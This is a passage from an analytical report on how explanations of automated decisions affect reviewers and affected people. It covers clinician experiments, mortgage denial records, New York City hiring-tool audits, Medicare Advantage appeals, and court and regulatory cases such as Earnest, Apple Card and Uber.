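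Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps marking the areas of the X-rays that had influenced each prediction. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
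|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

When the model's predictions were biased, clinicians who saw heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without any model.

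To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bones, realise that the model was using bone density as a sign of old age, and conclude that the prediction deserved little weight. A written list of reasons with "age" at the top would be easier to interpret, as would a list headed by "patient ID" in the example by Ribeiro and colleagues. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to expose bias, but weaker evidence against other kinds of explanation.

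### Accuracy and over-reliance in later research

A later review of research on clinicians, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), covered 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

When explanations help, the benefit can be small and uneven. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed possible skin cancers with a model's predictions alone and then with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to detecting melanomas and ruling them out, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent. The effect was small (d = 0.29), and 34 dermatologists improved while 20 did worse.

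*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5 per cent accurate alone, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. The review judged only 8 of 51 studies to have a low risk of bias.

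Average accuracy can also hide over-reliance. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Reviewers follow it in 80 of those 90 and correct it in 6 of the other 10, so they get 86 cases right. If an explanation persuades them to follow the model every time, they get 90 right but catch none of its mistakes. An institution that employs reviewers to catch mistakes needs to know how they respond to wrong advice.

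In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from scans and short descriptions. One group had no help. The others received one of three outputs from GPT-4, an older language model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 wrote these explanations along with its diagnoses, so they differ from the output of a separate method such as SHAP.

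Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). The list of five diagnoses did not clearly improve accuracy compared with no help.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that an explanation of the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for those who saw little or no explanation. Those who saw the list of five chose the wrong diagnosis at the top in 80 per cent of such cases. These comparisons are rough because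 GPT-4 made between four and seven errors in each format, and not always on the same cases.

Part of the benefit may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave a plain diagnosis. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues included only cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in every format. This restriction also removed many cases in which the model's help could have made a difference.

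The kind of explanation may affect over-reliance. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Chew in which clinical experts and laypeople assessed a physical condition. Participants over-relied on wrong AI assessments less when they saw counterfactuals than when they saw feature-based explanations. In the internship task with an awkward timetable, however, counterfactuals did worse than feature-based explanations. The two results are compatible, because checking whether an assessment is right is a different task from planning how to change a decision.

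Research that relies on clinicians' own ratings tends to be more favourable to explanations. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026) compared attributions, counterfactuals and rules as explanations of a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. All three increased clinicians' reported trust in the model and understanding of it. The paper takes this as a sign that explanations can improve decisions, but greater trust is useful only when the model is reliable. Two studies in the review of performance research are more encouraging, because clinicians trusted a model less after seeing an explanation of its incorrect advice.

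### When two explanations conflict

Few studies have shown people the conflicting explanations that reruns, different methods and retrained models can produce. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) did so in interviews with 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units, who looked at a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition triggers an alarm. For each of two patients, the prototype showed two explanation methods' lists of the three main factors behind the warning. For one patient, only one method named the vital sign that later triggered the alarm as the main factor. For the other, both methods listed that vital sign but ranked it differently.

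The clinicians were not very concerned about the differences, as long as the warning itself was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and three pointed out that different explanations can lead to the same clinical decision. Some discrepancies made them look at the output more critically, but three clinicians warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion.

This is reassuring for alerts that lead to a bedside examination. But the warnings were correct for both patients, so the interviews do not show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm. Rahman and colleagues also did not measure decision quality. Twelve of the 14 clinicians said they trusted a system more when it agreed with their own thinking, and one favoured a method because "it fits with my ground truth". A reviewer who accepts whichever explanation matches an existing opinion is unlikely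 to discover that the opinion is wrong.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) showed participants five pairs of explanations. In each pair, two different methods explained the same prediction for a record in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Participants said how far the explanations agreed and, if they saw a disagreement, which one they would rely on. The study examined how people choose between explanations, but not whether their choices lead to better decisions.

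People may respond differently to conflicting explanations. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), participants judged whether claims were true using two explanations, one about the content of the claim and one about the person who made it. When the two conflicted, some participants relied on the speaker's credibility, others relied on the wording of the claim, and a few remained unsure. If recruiters did the same, two of them could see the same pair of explanations for one applicant and reach different decisions. The comparison is loose because the explanations in this study drew on different information, whereas SHAP and LIME can disagree about the same inputs.

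*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) proposes reducing over-reliance on a model by showing people an explanation from a second model that reaches the opposite conclusion. In its experiment, participants classified 20 reviews as genuine or deceptive, with a planned 40 people in each of four groups. Because every group saw the same predictions and only the explanations differed, the design could isolate the effect of the opposing explanation. The technique can help only when an institution has a second model that disagrees about the decision, so it cannot help an applicant whom both models refuse for different reasons.

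*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports an experiment in which members of the public rated the fairness of a model, learned that a second model was equally accurate but made different mistakes, and rated the first model again. The experiment tests how people respond to model multiplicity when they are told about it, but refusal letters don't tell applicants about it. None of these studies gave an applicant two different lists of reasons for the same refusal.

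### From clinicians to recruiters and loan officers

Over-reliance may be harder to prevent in lending and hiring than in medicine. A clinician who doubts a prediction of pneumonia can examine the X-ray and laboratory results, and will often reach the right diagnosis without a model. A loan officer often has little information beyond the data the model used. Loan officers also never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, and recruiters never see how rejected candidates would have performed, so they get little feedback that could teach them when to distrust the score.

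Their task may be easier in one respect, because a recruiter who sees "sex" in a list of reasons doesn't need to interpret an image to recognise the problem. But if the list includes only a stand-in for the characteristic, such as the relationship field in Thackshanaramana's census data, a reviewer could easily overlook it.

Reviewers may also disregard explanations. Upadhyay and colleagues cite a qualitative study by Yacoby and colleagues of judges who used counterfactual explanations in pre-trial risk assessment. The judges misinterpreted the explanations at first, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise. That expertise may protect a defendant from a bad prediction, but the explanation then contributes nothing to the review.

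The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues also lends some support to Colorado's draft presumption that a system influenced a reviewer who saw its output and reached a decision consistent with it. Biased predictions made clinicians considerably less accurate, even though they could see the patient's details and were free to disagree.

An employer or lender could test its own reviewers with a method from *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026). In ten cases, the researchers gave clinicians a model's recommended insulin dose with a faulty explanation, made by shuffling the contributions among the inputs. Experts first checked that none of the shuffled explanations could pass for a rare but plausible case, and the clinicians did not know the explanations were faulty. An employer could do the same with old applications, pairing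 some scores with shuffled reasons and replacing other scores with wrong ones. If recruiters made the same decisions with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the explanations would not be helping them review the scores.

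## Records of practice: what is disclosed, audited and appealed

Companies that test their own explanations or reviewers rarely have to publish the results. Outsiders learn about systems in use mainly from interviews, mandatory disclosures and counts of appeals, each of which covers only part of the process from explanation to corrected decision.

### Who uses explanations inside organizations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organizations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, the best-known study of how organizations use explanations. About 20 interviewees were data scientists in technology and finance who did not yet use explanation tools. The others described tools already in use. Feature attributions, usually Shapley values, were the most common kind of explanation. The engineers who had built the models read them most often, to find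 faults before deployment. Staff experts, such as loan officers, were the second most frequent readers.

Bhatt and colleagues list eight systems that produce explanations. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators received them in the other three. None of the eight gave explanations to the person being scored. Even the system concerning access to Medicare, the only one that produced counterfactuals, gave them to engineers.

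Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Realistic counterfactuals were hard to find, and some explanations might have let outsiders reconstruct private data. Explanations also often contradicted expert judgment, partly because models had picked up accidental correlations. Some organizations therefore had an expert check each explanation before showing it to users. This check removes nonsensical explanations, but it could also remove evidence a person needs to contest a decision. For example, an explanation that lists "patient ID" as the top reason looks wrong to an expert because the model is wrong, and removing it would hide the model's error from the person affected.

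The sample was not representative. Most of the organizations with tools in use belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practice for the industry, and about a third of the people interviewed there worked for nonprofits. US lenders already had to give refused applicants reasons, so the eight examples do not show that applicants received none. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study at news organizations, still cites Bhatt and colleagues for the finding that engineers mainly use explanations for debugging. Neither study can show how banks, employers or hospitals use explanations today.

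### The reasons mortgage lenders record

Mortgage lending has the most detailed public records of reasons for refusal. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most US lenders report every application and its outcome. A CFPB report lists mandatory reasons for denial among the items new or revised in the 2018 data. About 4,768 institutions filed data for 2025, according to CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* (2026).

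Richardson's *A Stagnant Mortgage Market* (2026) analysed these records for the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which campaigns for fairer lending. Lenders can enter up to four reasons per denial. They cited the debt-to-income ratio, the share of monthly income that goes to debt payments, in 42 per cent of home purchase denials in 2025, up from 35 per cent in 2021. Over the same period, the share of denials citing too little cash for the down payment and closing costs rose from 8 to 12 per cent.

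Richardson attributes the change to higher interest rates and house prices, not stricter lenders. A $400,000 loan cost about $1,690 a month at the 3 per cent rates of 2021 and about $2,660 at 7 per cent in 2025. Someone earning $8,000 a month with $1,500 in other debt payments would have had a debt-to-income ratio of about 40 per cent in 2021 and 52 per cent in 2025. Advice can therefore go out of date even if the lender doesn't change its model. An applicant who pays off debts to reach a target ratio may still miss it because mortgage rates have since risen.

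Researchers can learn more from millions of these records than an applicant can from one notice. In *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, Garcia and Garriga (2026) studied more than 30 million home purchase applications from 2018 to 2024 and found that denial rates jump by 15 to 17 percentage points when the debt-to-income ratio reaches 50 per cent. A ratio of 43 per cent, which has a special status in federal mortgage rules, made little difference to denial rates. A notice that gives "debt-to-income ratio" as the reason need not mention either figure.

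The records also help with audits. After accounting for the lender and the applicant's finances, Garcia and Garriga found that Black applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely to be denied than White applicants. The public files omit credit scores, so the gap does not prove discrimination, but regulators can use it to decide where to investigate. The comparison relies on outcomes, so it would work even if lenders reported no reasons for denial.

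The denial rate depends on how analysts count. Richardson puts it at about 7 per cent, and Garcia and Garriga at about one in six for 2024. Garcia and Garriga's 526,000 denials are roughly 15 per cent of the applications that lenders either denied or turned into loans, so their rate may be higher partly because they leave out applications that people withdrew or never completed.

The recorded reasons are broad categories. The public files do not contain the letter, the method used to select the reason or the figure behind it. They do not show whether a model or an underwriter made the decision, and they leave out credit cards, car loans and personal loans.

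### How one company says it derives its reasons

To learn how companies generate explanations, outsiders depend largely on what those companies choose to publish. Upstart, whose models assess loan applicants, gives a fairly detailed account in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. The company computes a SHAP value for every input, adds up the values within groups of similar inputs, and ranks the groups by how much they counted against the applicant.

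The software then checks the direction of each reason. High balances usually count against applicants, but for some applicants low balances may count against them instead, so it compares the wording with the applicant's data and chooses the statement that fits better. If an input was missing, the notice cites a lack of information about, for instance, savings and investments, instead of implying that the savings were too small. A language model drafts the standard message for each group, a step Upstart planned to introduce by the end of 2024, and an employee revises it.

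If the procedure works as described, it avoids some of the problems found in experiments. Grouping similar inputs makes the reasons more stable. An employee can check a standard message once, whereas a language model that writes each letter from scratch can make a new mistake each time. The wording for missing data also helps applicants contest decisions, because someone who did report savings can tell that the information never arrived.

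Upstart's sample reason, "There is a high number of recent inquiries reported in your credit report," doesn't give the number of inquiries, so an applicant who made three can't tell from the notice that the file shows nine. The company also doesn't disclose its reference profile, how often its reasons change when it reruns the method, or how many applicants get approved after acting on them.

Regulators can examine such systems directly. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) covers examinations of lenders that use credit scoring models, including machine-learning models. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, the CFPB told lenders to test and validate their adverse action reasons rigorously, which lenders can do without publishing the results.

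### New York City's hiring law

Much less information is public about hiring tools. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates of the tool's use.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and gave employers a chance to correct them.

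| Employers | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer doesn't have to post anything if it doesn't use such a tool, or if it decides that its tool falls outside the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use identical software and have different obligations. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posted nothing is exempt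 or breaking the law.

The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or retail jobs.

Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit that shows a disparity, since a published audit could become evidence in a discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits may therefore be more favourable than the unpublished ones.

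Enforcement has done little to fill these gaps. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's audit of the city agency responsible, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had reviewed the public postings of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same postings. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the agency.

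The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. By November 2026 it had a new commissioner, a bigger budget and a new data analysis division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools to prepare for tougher enforcement.

### Why a bias audit gives a rejected applicant no reason

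Even a complete and accurate bias audit could not explain a person's rejection, because it compares groups. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find under the city's law up to early November 2024. The audits report how often a tool selects people of each sex and race, or scores them above the median. They divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no minimum.

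Each of the 60 rejected women in this example learns nothing from the audit about her own application, which the tool may have rejected for a gap in her CV, a missing qualification or a mistake in reading her file. Even a tool that picked half the applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1. The ratio could support a claim that the tool disadvantages women as a group, but she would still have no way to show that it misjudged her.

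The figures may not describe the employer that rejected the applicant. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit. Employers can also set different pass marks for the same scores. In 62 per cent of audits, the researchers could not identify which job the employer used the tool for. Some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address, which removed the results that applied when earlier applicants were rejected.

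Missing data also weaken the audits as evidence about groups. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 20 people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the rate for women would be 40 out of 120 and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the reported ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed the people with missing data resembled the rest.

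The notice to candidates comes closer to an individual explanation, because it must list the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses. But every candidate gets the same list, and the notice doesn't report how the tool scored them. Of the notices that Wright and colleagues found, only three mentioned the types of data the tool used.

### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

In healthcare, public records show how often patients challenge decisions and win. Medicare Advantage insurers require advance approval for many treatments and must report their decisions to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. The research organization KFF analysed these reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

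In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7 per cent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7 per cent of those appealed.

Appealed denials are not a random sample, so the fact that about 80 per cent of them are overturned does not show that 80 per cent of all denials are wrong. A doctor is more likely to appeal when the case is strong, the treatment is expensive or the office has staff for the paperwork. Patients suing over coverage algorithms have nonetheless cited high reversal rates as evidence of error. The table applies the 2024 rates to 1,000 denials, under two assumptions about the denials that nobody appealed. It counts every overturned denial as wrong and every upheld denial as right.

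| Per 1,000 denials | If 5% of unappealed denials are wrong | If 40% of unappealed denials are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 115 | 115 |
| Overturned on appeal | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong but never appealed | 44 | 354 |
| Wrong in total | 137 (14%) | 447 (45%) |

Both columns would produce the same published figures, which on their own show only that between 9 and 98 per cent of denials were wrong. The lower limit assumes that every unappealed denial was right, and the upper limit that every one was wrong. The error rate could therefore be above 80 per cent, for example if the sickest patients are the least able to appeal, but the reversal rate does not establish that it is.

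An overturned denial may have been correct given the file the insurer had. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In that case, a notice naming the missing document would have helped the patient more than an explanation of how a model weighed the file. Some upheld denials may also be wrong, because the insurer itself decides the first appeal.

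Reversal rates are a poor way to compare insurers. Centene overturned 95.5 per cent of appealed denials and Kaiser 51 per cent, but patients appealed only 1.6 per cent of Kaiser's denials, and Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals. Reversal rates also vary with the kind of care. In traditional Medicare, where far fewer services need advance approval, 22 per cent of appeals over certain outpatient hospital services succeeded in 2022, compared with 64 per cent of those over medical equipment and supplies. Medicare Advantage insurers have not had to break down their figures by service, though CMS is piloting more detailed reports in 2026 and expects to extend them to all plans in 2027.

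Independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of denials, including ones that nobody appealed, to measure the actual error rate. To determine how many errors came from software, they would also need to know which denials an algorithm influenced, and the insurers' reports do not include that information.

### Missing links between explanations and challenges

An explanation can help someone overturn a decision only if they receive it, understand it, find something to dispute and persuade a reviewer. The table shows which of these steps appear in the three sets of public records.

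| Step | Mortgage records | New York City hiring disclosures | Medicare Advantage reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason given to the person | Broad category only | No | No |
| How the institution derived the reason | No | No | No |
| Whether the person understood it or found an error | No | No | No |
| Whether the person challenged the decision | No | No | Totals only |
| What the reviewer saw and considered | No | No | No |
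| Whether the challenge succeeded | No | No | Totals only |

The row on reviewers matters because, in experiments, people who could overrule a model often followed its wrong advice. A table of appeals would show the same entry for a reviewer who upholds a refusal after reading new evidence and one who simply accepts the score again.

Neither mortgage lenders nor Medicare Advantage insurers report enough to show whether better explanations lead to more successful challenges. The lenders report why they denied applications but not whether anyone challenged the decisions, while the insurers' data on appeals leave out the reasons for denial. The share of Medicare Advantage denials that patients or doctors appealed rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024. Clearer notices could have caused that increase, but so could worse decisions or doctors' offices getting better at filing appeals.

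## Court and enforcement cases

Court files and regulators' reports can show how a dispute developed, from the notice a person received to the outcome, which public counts of denials and appeals cannot. But they mix findings with accusations. A complaint gives one side's allegations, which companies often deny even when they settle. When a judge lets a case proceed, the claim is legally possible but not yet proved.

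### Refusal letters with the wrong reasons

The student loan company Earnest agreed in 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's settlement with Earnest, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains allegations about the company's refusal letters. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them because the agreement took the place of a lawsuit.

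Earnest's models used applicants' educational details, such as the type of degree and the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan default associated with a college. When employees refused an application by hand, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The attorney general alleges that versions of this menu left out some of the educational inputs, and that employees who could not find the real reason chose another. An applicant whose college had lowered their score could therefore have received a letter giving a different reason for the refusal.

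Earnest also used a model to generate reasons for refusals automatically. According to the attorney general, this model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason. The application then went to an employee, who had to work out why the scoring model had refused it without any insight into that model.

An applicant could not have learned any of this from the letter. The attorney general's account draws on the menu in Earnest's database and on the company's written policies and internal messages. The legal basis was ECOA and Regulation B, which remained in force after the CFPB withdrew its circular telling lenders not to tick the nearest available reason. The settlement came two months after that withdrawal, so lenders still faced state enforcement.

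Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, which Regulation B does not require. It must also be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice. It has to document its automated decisions and keep those records for four years, maintain data on each applicant's inputs and the model's prediction, and list every model's parameters and dates of use. With these records, a reviewer could rerun the model that refused an applicant even after Earnest had retrained it. To reproduce the stated reasons, the reviewer would also need the settings of the explanation method, which the settlement does not specifically list.

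The settlement did less for people Earnest had already refused. It does not require Earnest to send them corrected letters or make new decisions, and the attorney general may choose whether any of the money goes to consumers. If Earnest used all the time allowed, its first compliance report was due around June 2026, with annual reports for three years after that.

### Reasons given to a regulator but not to customers

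In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, made new customers wait six months before asking for a higher limit.

According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), an Apple co-founder then reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's. The bank reviewed both couples' files again and, within days, raised the women's limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped the six-month wait.

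The department investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women and found no violation. It used regression analysis to compare nearly 400,000 New York applicants while adjusting for differences in their finances. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. This evidence cannot show whether the credit characteristics themselves are fair, and the department acknowledged that credit scores can reflect past discrimination.

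Explanations of individual decisions played a secondary role. The department asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained to the department, and in every case the bank identified factors such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. The department judged the decisions consistent with the bank's credit policy. It did not publish the bank's method for identifying these factors, so outsiders cannot tell whether another method would have ranked them differently.

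The complainants had not received these reasons. According to the department, federal law required lenders to explain refusals but not the amount or terms of credit they granted. Many complainants believed that spouses who shared their finances should get the same terms, but their credit files differed. In some couples, for example, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. A customer who learned this could have checked whether it was true and seen how to build a stronger credit record. Without an explanation, customers could reasonably be suspicious of a large difference between a husband's and wife's credit terms.

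The higher limits are harder to interpret because the department does not report an error in either woman's file and because the bank acted amid intense publicity. A second review helped the two women, and neither had an explanation to base a challenge on.

The inquiry also produced rare figures on recourse. In June 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs introduced Path to Apple Card, which gives some refused applicants step-by-step instructions, such as reducing card debt or paying overdue balances. Applicants who complete the steps satisfactorily are supposed to get the card. This commitment protects them if the model changes before they reapply. By March 2021, when the department published its report and ended the inquiry, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The first participants were only just finishing, so these figures do not give a success rate. They also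 do not show how many participants would have qualified without the programme, or how many later repaid what they borrowed.

### Formulas that people could not check

In the United States, the Constitution also forbids public bodies to take away certain jobs and benefits without due process, which includes a fair opportunity to challenge the decision. Teachers in Houston and disabled people in Idaho relied on this protection to contest calculations they could not see.

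The Houston school district rated teachers partly by a value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher contributed to pupils' progress on tests. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and treated its formulas and code as trade secrets. Teachers received their scores but could not recalculate them, even though a low score could contribute to a teacher losing their job.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge ruled in May 2017 that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial. The teachers did not have to show that any particular score was wrong. The district had acknowledged that mistakes could happen and that it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might alter other teachers' scores. Even the teachers' expert, who had more access to the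 code than a teacher would get, could not reproduce the scores.

The judge rejected the teachers' broader argument that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational basis for job decisions. The constitutional problem was that the affected teachers could not verify their scores. The parties settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not check.

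A feature attribution would have met only part of the teachers' objection. If it showed that one pupil's results had lowered a teacher's score, the teacher might have noticed that the pupil was never in the class. But if the code contained an error, the attribution would have divided the wrong score among the inputs, and the shares would still have added up to that score.

In Idaho, access to a formula and its data revealed errors that explanations of individual decisions would probably not have revealed. The state's Medicaid programme, which pays for healthcare for people with low incomes, set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. A new formula reduced many of these budgets, and the notices gave the new amount but no adequate reason for the cut. The state called the formula a trade secret until a court made it disclose how the calculation worked.

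The plaintiffs' side then examined how the state had built the formula. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its original records because they were incomplete or contained errors, and the remaining records did not properly represent the people whose budgets the formula would set. In March 2016 the federal court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* found that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. In a settlement the court approved in 2017, the state agreed to develop a new method.

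Suppose the Idaho formula had subtracted $4,000 from the budget of anyone who lived with relatives. An attribution could have reported that amount faithfully, and every rerun could have given the same figure. But only the underlying records would have shown whether $4,000 was a sensible estimate of the difference in the cost of care.

Arkansas used software to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly Medicaid recipients would receive. Nurses had previously set the hours using their own judgment. With the software, an assessor entered answers to a long questionnaire, and the program placed each person in a category with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32, and the assessor could not explain why.

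During the litigation, lawyers for the recipients obtained details of the rules and questioned the people responsible for the system. This revealed that the software did not properly account for diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours.

An accurate attribution might have helped here, because a person who saw that their diabetes had not affected the decision could have asked whether that was intended. To prove a mistake, however, they would have needed to compare the software with the official rules. A coding error is a much stronger ground for reversal than an intuition that diabetes ought to matter, because it means the state departed from its own standard.

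In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the recipients won on a procedural argument rather than on the coding errors. They argued that the state had adopted the new method without properly notifying the public and inviting comments, so they did not have to prove that the software had miscalculated anyone's hours. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system in November 2017, and a trial judge struck down the rule in May 2018. The state introduced a different assessment system in 2019.

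### Whether a person made the decision

Under European law, a person may be able to challenge an automated decision without showing that it was wrong. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the GDPR to find out how software affected their work. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided their cases on 4 April 2023.

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, but its messages to them were too general for them to answer the accusation. Uber maintained that members of a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and ordered it to explain the logic of the automated decisions.

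The court also ordered Ola to disclose information about its automated decisions and profiles of drivers, including their fraud probability scores. Both companies had objected on trade secret grounds. The court accepted that trade secrets could justify withholding some information, but not the main factors behind a decision or the role those factors had played. The EU's Court of Justice set a similar standard two years later in the Dun and Bradstreet case.

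The drivers did not immediately get usable information after winning access. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had not adequately complied with the order to explain deactivations. A right to an explanation can thus lead to a second dispute over whether the company has provided one.

The Dutch data protection authority later reached its own findings about Uber, which the European Data Protection Board summarises in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the authority, software temporarily deactivated drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had made these decisions without human involvement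 and had not told drivers enough about them. It also stated that the violations had ended.

*Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives two examples of what the software flagged: taking unnecessary detours that raised the fare, and accepting trips that the driver did not intend to complete. A driver who received the date and route of a supposed detour could answer the suspicion of fraud by replying that a road was closed. But the authority's finding does not depend on whether the driver cheated, because a fully automated suspension can be unlawful even if the driver did.

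Uber calls the fine disproportionate and has appealed, and no court has given a final decision. According to Stanciuc, Uber says that the suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reports that Uber says it no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, and that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions. The two accounts differ on whether Uber automated permanent deactivations in the past. Records of who reviewed each deactivation, and what they did, would be much better evidence than either statement.

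Patients make a similar allegation against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in November 2023. They allege that the company relied on a tool called nH Predict to end payment for nursing facility care against the advice of patients' doctors. The tool uses the records of earlier patients to predict how long a patient will need such care. The plaintiffs also allege that the company refused to show people the tool's reports because they were proprietary. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not make coverage decisions.

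In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law displaced them, but allowed two contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth had told members in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge did not decide whether software had made those decisions. If the plaintiffs prove that it did, they may be able to show a breach of contract without establishing how the software reached any prediction.

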